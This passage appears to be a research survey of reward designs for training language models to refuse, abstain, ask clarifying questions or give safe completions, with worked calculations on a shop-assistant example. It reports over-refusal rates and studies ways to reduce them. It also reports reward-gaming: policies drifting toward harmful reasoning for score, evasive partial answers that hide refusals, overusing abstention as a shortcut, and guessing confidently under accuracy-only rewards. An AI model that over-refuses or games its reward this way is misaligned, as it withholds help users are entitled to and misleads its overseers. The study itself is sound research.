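Training the conversation model alone with the same reward $R_c$ achieved most of the drop in over-refusal, from 25.7% to 8.6%, and WaltzRL reduced it by only one more point. Adding the feedback model mainly improved safety, cutting unsafe replies from 12.2% to 3.7%. The improvement reward also helped safety rather than over-refusal. Giving the feedback model the revised reply's reward instead of the improvement in reward raised unsafe replies to 8.4% and lowered over-refusals slightly, to 6.7%.

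The system with true labels used a stock sentence to tell an untrained conversation model whether its draft was unsafe or over-refusing. This system had a 16.6% over-refusal rate, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs detailed reasons before it will reverse a refusal. But WaltzRL also trained the conversation model, so a fairer comparison is with the version that left that model untrained. In that comparison, detailed feedback reduced over-refusals by only 2.4 points and unsafe replies by 1.9 points.

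WaltzRL trains on several model turns but only one user message. The user never replies to a refusal or clarifies a request, so the feedback model has to infer what the user meant.

### Asking before answering or refusing

A policy can be trained to ask the user a question instead of answering or refusing. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, do this with SAFE-PRO, a method for models that read images and text. In their example, a user shows a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. Using one product is fine, but mixing them releases chlorine gas, so the model asks whether the user intends to use one or both.

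Training covers several turns with a simulated user, who sometimes gives a safe answer and sometimes a dangerous one. The reward for the whole dialogue has four parts:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{safe}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{help}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{over}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{eff}}$$

$R_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 if a judge finds the final answer safe, $R_{\text{help}}$ scores the dialogue's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and $R_{\text{over}}$ is 1 if the model refused a harmless request. The efficiency bonus favors dialogues with fewer questions. With $k$ questions out of a maximum of three, it is

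$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3-k}{2}.$$

Each question therefore lowers the reward by $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. Leaving helpfulness aside, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a safe final answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. If efficiency had the same weight as safety, the question would have to raise that chance by more than 50 points. Cai and colleagues ran into this problem when they borrowed rewards from earlier work on clarifying questions, because the efficiency term discouraged questions exactly where a wrong guess was dangerous.

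They also report that the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe answers when safety and over-refusal had similar weights. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the policy cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and half of them are harmful. Ignoring helpfulness, and counting only the cost of a question for efficiency, the average rewards are:

| Behavior | Weights of 1 and 1 | Weights of 1 and 0.3 |
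|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always refuse | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Ask, then answer or refuse correctly | 0.975 | 0.975 |

With equal weights, answering and refusing earn the same reward, so a batch with more harmful requests moves the policy towards refusal, and the next batch may move it back. With weights of 1 and 0.3, a policy that has not yet learned to ask settles on refusing, which is at least safe. Asking is the best option in both columns, but the policy has to learn it first, so SAFE-PRO begins with supervised training on example dialogues that contain questions.

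SAFE-PRO training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's over-refusal rate from 24.6% to 19.7% on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The same group's earlier method, in which the model cannot ask questions, had raised the rate to 38.4%. In multi-turn dialogues where the simulated user had a dangerous aim, the SAFE-PRO model gave unsafe answers in 15.8% of cases, compared with 41.2% for the earlier method. The SAFE-PRO model asked an average of 0.62 questions per dialogue.

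The ablations suggest that a refusal penalty isn't enough by itself. Over-refusal was 33.5% without the penalty and 35.2% with the penalty but without the ability to ask. When the user's aim is unclear and the policy cannot ask about it, the policy still tends to refuse, because the penalty of 0.3 is smaller than the loss from an unsafe answer.

A rule partly determines when the policy asks a question. At each reasoning step, the system averages a measure of the model's uncertainty and the estimated risk, both between 0 and 1, and triggers a question if the average reaches 0.65. Cai and colleagues point out that this rule misses cases where the model is completely confident in a dangerous assumption. Its uncertainty is then 0, so the average cannot exceed 0.5 and the system does not trigger a question.

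### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Reasoning might also help a policy tell harmless requests from harmful ones, but the reasoning of current models often just justifies a decision they have already made. Kim and Kumar therefore encourage a model to explore the harmful interpretation of a request before it answers. Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward, by contrast, penalizes unsafe reasoning as heavily as an unsafe reply.

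Their method, SEAR, trains on single prompts, half of them harmful. On harmful prompts, a moderation model scores the harmfulness $M$ of the reasoning $z$ and of the answer $y$, and each part earns its own reward:

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(M(z),\, 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M(y)$$

The 0.3 cap keeps the policy from gaining reward by making its reasoning increasingly harmful. On harmless prompts, a single helpfulness reward covers the whole output and includes a check for refusals.

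Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and gave the sum to every token. The policy quickly learned to write safe answers, after which only more harmful reasoning could raise its score. Harmful reasoning then spread to harmless prompts and made the answers there less helpful. They next skipped outputs whose answers were already as safe as possible, but this made the reasoning less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together in the underlying model.

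Separate rewards avoid both problems. Consider four outputs for one harmful prompt, with invented scores:

| Output | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Advantage from the sum | Separate advantages (reasoning, answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores, then refuses | 0.3 | 1.0 | +1.15 | +1.00, +0.58 |
| Refuses without exploring | 0 | 1.0 | +0.23 | −1.00, +0.58 |
| Refuses without exploring | 0 | 1.0 | +0.23 | −1.00, +0.58 |
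| Explores, then helps | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.61 | +1.00, −1.73 |

In the last output, summing the rewards penalizes the exploration along with the harmful answer, while separate rewards reinforce the exploration and penalize only the answer. This is the same credit problem that arises between turns of a conversation, but within a single reply.

Kim and Kumar tested safety on attack prompts and compliance on three sets of ambiguous but harmless prompts, then combined the two rates using the quadratic mean. SEAR, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930. Training with the summed reward gave 0.910, and training with the answer reward alone gave 0.892. All three runs used the same data and refusal check, so the differences come from how the trainer rewarded the reasoning. An earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909.

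The quadratic mean is a lenient way to combine the two rates. A model that resisted every attack and refused every harmless request would still score 0.71. Rates of 1.0 and 0.8 also score slightly higher than two rates of 0.9. A gain of 0.02 could therefore come from either safety or compliance.

Another test replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text written by a different model. On Fortress, one of two sets of harmful prompts, the answers' average safety score was 0.815 for SEAR, 0.798 for the summed reward and 0.769 for the answer reward alone. The model trained with SEAR thus seems to have learned to give a safe answer even after harmful reasoning. But in one published example, the model reasons through how to blackmail someone before declining, so a company using this method would have to hide the reasoning from users.

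### Scoring the reply instead of the decision to refuse

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI remove the choice between refusing and complying from the reward. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to refuse based on the user's apparent intent. It fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, then refused a blunter version that asked for the same figures.

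Their reward instead scores the reply for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how to open a lockbox without its key. The customer may have lost the key, or the box may be someone else's. With invented scores, three replies compare as follows:

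| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $h \cdot s$ | $h + s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for picking the lock | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Offers a replacement key on proof of purchase | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.7 |

If the reward were the sum of the safety and helpfulness scores, a bare refusal would earn at least 1 for being safe. When the scores are multiplied, it earns almost nothing, so the policy has to give a useful reply to score well. But the lock-picking instructions still outscore the bare refusal, because a low safety score times a high helpfulness score exceeds the refusal's 0.10. To prevent this, the safety score has to be close to zero for dangerous replies, and the researchers do give severe violations a 0.

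Before reinforcement learning, the policy learns from supervised examples to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. The reward then depends only on the final reply to a prompt, so this is single-turn training.

A controlled experiment compared two otherwise identical models, one trained with safe-completion training and one trained to refuse, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts but only slightly for harmless ones. The method therefore mostly replaced bare refusals of harmful requests with more useful refusals, and the evidence that it reduces over-refusal is weaker.

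Human reviewers agreed with the automatic scores. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

OpenAI built the safe-completion method into its GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate as its main safety metric. This is the share of cases in which the model's reply and actions break no safety policy. A bare refusal passes this test, so OpenAI measures over-refusal separately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses harmless ones less often. The evaluations now cover the actions models take with tools, as well as conversations in which no single message reveals the user's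 intent.

### What a partial answer can leak or hide

Replacing refusals with partial answers is risky because a general answer may still help someone do harm. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. About 22% of the replies to ambiguous requests were general answers on the original topic, and a judge model rated a high proportion of these unsafe. These answers left out the steps but often revealed how something works or where its weak points are. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help were rated unsafe much less often.

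For the lockbox, a general explanation of why cheap locks fail could help a thief, while instructions for ordering a replacement key would not. The product reward can account for this finding if the explanation gets a low safety score. But OpenAI's policy permits some general answers, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work, so training a model to follow that policy would not discourage such answers.

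Yuan and colleagues reply that the remaining failures are milder. They tested GPT-5 Thinking and o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks and graded how much harm each unsafe reply could do. The harm was moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies and in 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies overall. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, but the controlled pair showed the same shift towards less harmful failures on the wider set of prompts.

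A partial answer can also hide a refusal. If the assistant answers the lockbox question with two paragraphs on the history of locks, the customer may not realize that it has withheld anything. Yuan and colleagues address this by counting a transparent refusal as a form of help. But the same helpfulness score also covers partial answers, so a long evasive reply could still earn credit as one. Their human reviewers saw two replies side by side, so they could spot missing content more easily than a customer who sees only one.

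Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward is more exposed to this problem. Its cap applies to open refusals, even those that offer a good alternative, while a reply that silently changes the subject keeps its full helpfulness score. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, so the user can still see that the model has declined.

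## Rewards for declining when the answer cannot be known

Some harmless requests have no answer that the policy could reliably give. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant which replacement lid fits their kettle, but doesn't say which model they own. The most popular lid fits 60% of customers' kettles. The assistant can name that lid, or it can abstain and explain that it needs the model number. Which reply training favors depends on how heavily the reward function penalizes a wrong answer.

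### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which beats abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75. Naming the popular lid would earn $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$, so the assistant should abstain. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the guess earns 0.2. With no penalty the threshold is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

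*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading is a main reason why models keep stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 times, but under this grading it still scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for abstaining. The argument is mainly about evaluations, but it applies equally to a training reward that scores only accuracy.

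"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. A model that knows the threshold can adjust to it. If the threshold is hidden, no single imperfect model is best for every penalty.

A designer can also reward abstention itself. If that reward is $a$, the threshold becomes $(a+c)/(1+c)$. Yue and Vance gave 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, while *TruthRL* gives 0 and −1. The threshold is 0.5 in both cases. Doubling the first set of rewards and subtracting 1 gives the second, so standard GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

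*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives an abstention a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. The threshold is then 1, so a policy that always abstained would get the maximum reward. A separate penalty for drifting away from the original model keeps the trained model answering. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

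### Training on accuracy alone

Several experiments confirm that rewarding only accuracy discourages abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei et al.) compares two rewards for training Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy-only reward gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions, while the three-level reward gives abstentions 0. The table shows percentages averaged over four sets of factual questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
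|---|---|---|---|
| *Without documents* | | | |
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Accuracy only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three levels | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| *With retrieved documents* | | | |
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Accuracy only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three levels | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The accuracy-only model answers the most questions correctly, but it no longer abstains. Using the three-level reward instead lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 points and removes well over half of the wrong answers.

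The difference comes from how GRPO compares outputs within a group. If a group contains one abstention and three wrong answers, the accuracy-only reward scores them all the same and the policy learns nothing. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstention scores below the average. Abstaining therefore never has a positive advantage under this reward. Under the three-level reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, which again gives the threshold of 0.5. A group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers therefore favors abstaining, although Wei and colleagues describe every group with a correct answer as penalizing it.

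The same loss occurs in mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on solvable competition problems and then tested them on problems with missing or contradictory information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test set before training and 8% afterwards, although the prompt invited it to say "I don't know".

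In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on Countdown puzzles, in which the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Rewarding only accuracy cut refusals from 13.9% to 0.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 7.9% to 2.2% for Qwen3-14B. On Sudoku puzzles, which were not used in training, Qwen3-8B's refusals rose slightly, from 10.6% to 13.1%. The drop in refusals may therefore be largest on the kind of task used in training.

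### Whether models learn the threshold

The formula determines which questions an ideal policy answers, but a trained model doesn't necessarily follow it question by question. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before this training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, which gives a break-even penalty of $0.701/0.299$, or about 2.34. They trained the model with penalties below and above this value.

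| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The model answered nearly every problem at the first three penalty settings and almost none at the highest, where it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A policy that applied the rule to each problem would have abstained on more and more problems as the penalty grew.

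A likely reason is that "I don't know" is the same reply to every problem, so making it more likely on a hard one also makes it more likely on an easy one. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of carry-over in other experiments, where models judged whether programs were correct or whether a conclusion followed from given rules.

In the run with a penalty of 2.9, the model kept answering because its accuracy on the problems it answered rose past the required 75% within 40 steps. It was also slightly selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest.

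The abstentions in *TruthRL* look more selective. Without documents, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by only 1.1 points from its untrained level while its wrong answers fell by 32.6 points, so most of the new abstentions must have replaced wrong answers. Perhaps a larger model can tell which facts it knows more easily than a small one can tell which sums it will get wrong. But *KARL* (2026) reports a run with the same reward in which abstentions increased rapidly while accuracy declined. Once every output in a group abstains, all advantages are zero and learning stops.

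*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) argues that the three-level reward fixes the threshold for abstaining at 0.5 however hard the questions are. It instead bases the abstention reward on how often the model's sampled attempts succeed. Abstaining earns 1 if all attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

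This leaves the threshold at a success rate of one half, where abstaining and attempting both still earn 0, but it strengthens the incentive on either side. On a question the policy never gets right, abstaining now beats attempting by 2 points instead of 1.

### Labeling questions as unanswerable

A trainer who knows which questions have no answer can reward abstention on those questions only. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable versions, which another model made by deleting a key number, for example. "I don't know" received a reward of 1 on these problems and 0 on solvable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way declined 85% of the unanswerable test problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training, but its accuracy on GSM8K was lower, at 85% instead of 90%.

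The right proportion depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still declined only 4% of those problems with the 10% mix and didn't learn to abstain until the mix reached 30%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 50% mix lowered average accuracy on solvable problems from about 36% to 25%.

This reward teaches a narrower skill than a penalty for wrong answers does. The policy learns to recognize defective questions, but not to recognize when it doesn't know the answer to a solvable one. On a solvable problem, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so the policy should still guess when the problem is too hard for it.

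Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because abstention carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. But all the answerable questions in the test were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored even better.

Rewarding correct refusals may also teach a model to refuse questions it could answer. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions from supplied documents and to write "NO-RES" when the documents lacked the answer. The right output received a bonus, and the wrong one, including a needless refusal, received an equal penalty. Averaged over four datasets, correct refusals rose from 62.7% to 94.6%, but refusals of answerable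 questions also rose, from 9.9% to 35.9%.

Needless refusals became much more common on the datasets the model had not trained on. On the training dataset's test questions, they rose only from 7.5% to 11.4%. On StrategyQA, where the documents often imply the answer without stating it, they rose from 9.2% to 64.2%. Adding a reward for reasoning that was more relevant to the question than any single document reduced the average rate of needless refusals to 28.2%, with correct refusals still at 90.3%.

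### Waiting for the next message

In a conversation, an abstention can also buy information. When the assistant says that it needs the model number, the customer may supply it. Let $v$ be the expected reward for guessing now, $w$ the expected reward for answering once the missing fact has arrived, and $q$ the chance that the next message contains it. If the fact doesn't arrive, the assistant can still guess or abstain. Waiting one turn is then worth

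$$\gamma\,\big[\,q\,w + (1-q)\max(v, 0)\,\big].$$

With a penalty of 1, guessing the popular lid earns 0.2, so a policy trained on single exchanges should guess. Suppose the customer supplies the model number 70% of the time, and the assistant is then right 95% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.9. If the customer doesn't supply it, the assistant guesses the popular lid. With a discount of 0.9, waiting earns $0.9 \times (0.63 + 0.06) = 0.62$, about three times as much as guessing immediately. The assistant should guess immediately only if its chance of being right exceeds about 0.89, compared with 0.5 in a single exchange. If the customer never supplied the model number, waiting would earn only 0.18, and guessing immediately would be better.

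Waiting can earn a higher reward than guessing even without a penalty for wrong answers. The guess then earns 0.6 and waiting earns 0.76. This assumes that the assistant can answer only once. If it can guess now and correct itself later, and only the last answer counts, guessing doesn't seem to lower its reward.

Li and colleagues, whose *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* simulates whole conversations during training, argue that an early guess does have a cost. It stays in the conversation, and the model then finds it harder to take in the details that follow. Their method, RLAAR, divides a mathematics or programming problem into as many as five pieces and reveals one per turn. Some conversations end before all the pieces have appeared, which leaves the problem unsolvable. The reward depends only on the last reply:

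$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the problem is complete and the answer is correct} \\ 1 & \text{if pieces are missing and the reply contains "Abstain"} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The trainer scores only the last reply, but this reward can also train the policy to wait on earlier turns. After two pieces of the problem, the policy's input doesn't show whether the conversation will stop there. Abstaining earns 1 if it stops and doesn't reduce the reward if it continues, so the best policy is to abstain on every turn until the problem is complete.

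Long conversations rarely end in a correct answer early in training, so the model starts with complete problems and then moves to problems split into two pieces. Training adds another piece whenever the average reward reaches 80% of its level in the first stage.

Li and colleagues report two scores. Retained accuracy is accuracy on problems revealed piece by piece, as a percentage of accuracy when all the pieces arrive in one message. Correct abstention is the share of unsolvable problems that the policy identifies as unsolvable, as graded by a judge model. For Qwen3-8B, averaged over four kinds of task, retained accuracy rose from 62.6% to 75.1% and correct abstention from 33.5% to 73.4%. Supervised training on a stronger model's conversations left retained accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.7%, and raised correct abstention only to 49.0%.

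Retained accuracy also rose on tasks outside the training data, from 60.6% to 81.4% on database queries but only from 49.0% to 53.7% on tasks that require calls to other programs.

The share of unsolvable conversations turned out to be critical. These are the results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

| Unsolvable conversations in training | Retained accuracy | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
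| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Training only on solvable conversations again made the model abstain less. When 10% of the conversations were unsolvable, both abstention and accuracy improved, so learning to abstain also helped the model solve problems. At 50%, the model abstained on most unsolvable problems but lost most of its accuracy. Li and colleagues explain that the model overuses abstention because it is much easier to learn than solving.

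A short calculation shows when that shortcut pays. If a share $m$ of conversations is unsolvable, a policy that always abstains earns $m$. A policy that always answers, and solves a share $s$ of the solvable problems, earns $(1-m)s$. Always abstaining is better when

$$m > \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 30% of the mathematics and programming test problems when they arrived in pieces. If the training problems were equally hard, the two policies would break even when 23% of conversations were unsolvable, and in the table, retained accuracy starts to fall sharply between 20% and 30%. A stronger model could presumably tolerate a larger share of unsolvable conversations.

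### When the policy never tries refusing

Rewards for abstaining have nothing to reinforce if the policy never abstains. One remedy, as with refusals of harmful requests, is supervised training before reinforcement learning. *Abstain-R1* uses roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in this supervised stage, so that the model does not begin reinforcement learning biased towards answering or abstaining.

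Guan and colleagues instead create the missing refusals during reinforcement learning. Their method, CaRL, uses the three-level reward. Whenever an attempt fails, the trainer makes a second version of it:

1. It keeps the model's reasoning up to the point just before the final answer.
2. It inserts an apology that the model cannot solve the problem, and introduces an account of how far it got.
3. The model writes a short summary of what it tried.
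4. The new version joins the training batch with a reward of 0, next to the failed attempt with −1.

Suppose all four attempts at a puzzle fail. Every advantage would be zero without the added refusals. The trainer adds four, so the group contains four rewards of −1 and four of 0, which gives the failures an advantage of −1 and the refusals +1. If three of the four attempts succeed, the trainer adds only one refusal, which gets an advantage of −0.5. The added refusals therefore don't train the policy to give up on puzzles it usually solves.

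The table gives the results on Countdown in percent. "Wrong when unsolved" is the share of unsolved puzzles for which the model gave a wrong solution instead of refusing.

| Model and training | Correct | Refused | Wrong when unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-8B* | | | |
| None | 59.7 | 13.9 | 65.5 |
| Accuracy only | 64.1 | 0.3 | 99.0 |
| Three-level reward | 62.7 | 0.5 | 99.0 |
| CaRL | 61.0 | 37.2 | 7.0 |
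| *Qwen3-14B* | | | |
| None | 63.3 | 7.9 | 78.6 |
| Accuracy only | 56.4 | 2.2 | 95.0 |
| Three-level reward | 68.2 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| CaRL | 67.3 | 32.5 | 1.0 |

On the smaller model, the three-level reward preserved refusals no better than an accuracy reward alone, and raising the reward for a refusal to 0.5 didn't help. On the larger model, the three-level reward worked fairly well by itself, though Guan and colleagues give no firm explanation for the difference beyond model size. CaRL reduced wrong solutions on both models without lowering accuracy below its level before training.

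Sudoku is a good test of whether the models learned when to give up. After supervised training on a mixture of correct solutions and refusals, Qwen3-8B refused 95% of the puzzles and solved none. With CaRL, it solved 46.3%, almost as many as before training, and refused 36.6%. The larger model's solve rate, however, fell from 50.8% to 44.9%.

Refusing earlier also saves computation. Guan and colleagues found that the CaRL version of Qwen3-8B wrote 25% shorter replies on GPQA, while its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. But these are all single-turn tasks. In a conversation, a policy trained this way might refuse when it could have asked for the missing fact.

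### Running every alternative

An agent with tools can do more than answer or abstain. If a customer requests a refund without an order number, the assistant can ask for the number, search for the order under the customer's name, or refund the most recent order without confirming that it is the right one. A record of the conversation contains only the result of the choice the assistant made.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, therefore save the state of a simulated environment and try every available kind of action from that point. The four kinds are asking the user, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. They have no separate action for handing the case to a person. After the chosen action, the agent continues as usual to the end of the task, and each run gets the score

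$$y = \text{success} - \lambda \cdot \text{cost} - \eta \cdot \text{critical error},$$

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization. In the refund example, with both weights at 1 and invented costs, a successful search that costs 0.1 scores 0.9. Asking the customer also succeeds but costs 0.2, so it scores 0.8. Paying for the wrong order scores −1.1 if the payment lacked authorization.

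The researchers collected 3,115 such outcomes from 1,036 decision points and used them to train SURE-Act, a small separate model that predicts the score of each action and selects the kind of action the agent should take next. The agent itself does not change. REFUEL also runs alternatives from the same point, but it compares two sampled replies and updates the policy directly.

A controller that intervened throughout the task overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered its overall score by 0.071. The training data covered one intervention followed by the agent's normal behavior, so it gave little guidance on repeated interventions. Liu and colleagues added a rule that returns control to the agent after the controller proposes the same kind of action three times in a row. With this rule, the score rose by 0.034 on development-set tasks.

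On new kinds of task, the gains were 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025 for agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The confidence intervals for the two smaller agents include zero. The experiments also did not establish that the learned controller was better than a fixed schedule of actions that intervened about as often.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the labeling three times, the action labeled best changed at 345 of 725 decision points, so running each alternative once is a weak basis for deciding when an agent should ask. The final system also made critical errors more often in every evaluation for which they report such errors, even though the score penalizes them.

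## Training on refusals by the other party

Suppose a shop's AI assistant suggests a new lid for a customer's kettle, and the customer declines. A trainer can penalize the assistant for this refusal, but the penalty can change only what the assistant writes before the customer responds. Whether that change makes the assistant more useful depends largely on why the customer declined. The other party may also be a search tool or another model. For example, automated red-team models learn partly from the refusals of the model they test.

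### Remarks that invite a non-answer

An early version of the idea comes from Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. Chatbots of the time learned by imitating film subtitles, and they often produced "I don't know" because it is a common line that fits almost any context. Two such chatbots talking to each other soon got stuck repeating dull remarks. The researchers let two simulated speakers converse and gave each utterance $a$ a reward for making dull replies unlikely:

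$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s} \log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(s \mid a)$$

$S$ is a manually written list of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", $N_S$ is the length of the list, and $N_s$ is the number of words in reply $s$. The probability comes from a fixed chatbot trained only to imitate. If that chatbot gives each of the four words in "I have no idea" a probability of 0.5, this reply contributes 0.69 to the average. At 0.1 per word, it contributes 2.30. The reward depends on a prediction, so the score can fall even if nobody gives the dull reply.

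The full reward discouraged dull replies (weight 0.25) and repetition (0.25) and favored coherence (0.5). Simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the starting model and 2.68 for pure imitation. However, the researchers counted a conversation as over when a speaker gave a dull reply or nearly repeated itself, so length measured much the same things that the reward encouraged. Human judges, who provide a better check, preferred the new model's conversations in 72% of comparisons and the starting model's in 12%, though for single replies the split was only 40% to 36%.

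The trained model tended to end its turn with a question. When asked its age, it answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?", while the starting model had just said "I'm 16." In some conversations, the speakers still repeatedly asked for each other's name and age, because the repetition penalty compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a handwritten reward cannot cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards from real people would be better.

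In the kettle example, this reward could discourage the assistant from asking for the model number, which is a useful question. Many customers would honestly answer "I have no idea," and the assistant would then know to identify the kettle some other way.

### Rejected recommendations

Conversational recommenders receive actual rejections. On each turn, such a system either asks about the user's tastes or suggests items. EAR, the method in *Estimation-Action-Reflection* (2020), earns a reward of 1 for a successful recommendation and 0.1 for asking about an attribute that the user likes. It loses 0.1 on every turn and 0.3 if the user quits. EAR has no separate penalty for a rejected recommendation, but a later recommender, *SAPIENT* (2024), does. *Multi-view Hypergraph Contrastive Policy Learning for Conversational Recommendation* (2023) describes the same scheme as SAPIENT's in words, with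 weak penalties for rejections and a strong one for ending without success.

The explicit penalty changes less than one might expect. Adding up EAR's rewards for each event gives nearly the same numbers as SAPIENT's:

| Event | EAR, including the cost of the turn | SAPIENT |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts a recommendation | 0.9 | 1 |
| The user likes an attribute | 0 | 0.01 |
| The user rejects a recommendation | −0.1 | −0.1 |
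| The user rejects an attribute | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| The conversation ends without success | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The schemes differ for multiple-choice questions, where SAPIENT adds up the scores of all the options. If a question offers four attributes and the user wants one, the turn scores $0.01 - 0.3 = -0.29$, almost as bad as running out of turns. Yet the user's answer is helpful, since the accepted attribute and the three rejected ones all narrow the search.

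No published experiment appears to vary the rejection penalty and count how often the system then asks or recommends. The nearest test is the one in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, where a large penalty for repeated questions lowered the success rate. A small calculation shows what to expect. Suppose again that the most popular lid fits 60% of kettles, but that every customer can supply the model number, which settles the matter. With SAPIENT's rewards and EAR's discount of 0.7, asking first earns $0.01 + 0.7 = 0.71$. Suggesting the popular lid first, and asking only if the customer rejects it, earns

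$$0.6 + 0.4\,(-\rho + 0.7 \times 0.71) \approx 0.80 - 0.4\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the penalty for a rejection. At the usual 0.1, the guess earns 0.76 and the policy should guess. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.22, it should ask first.

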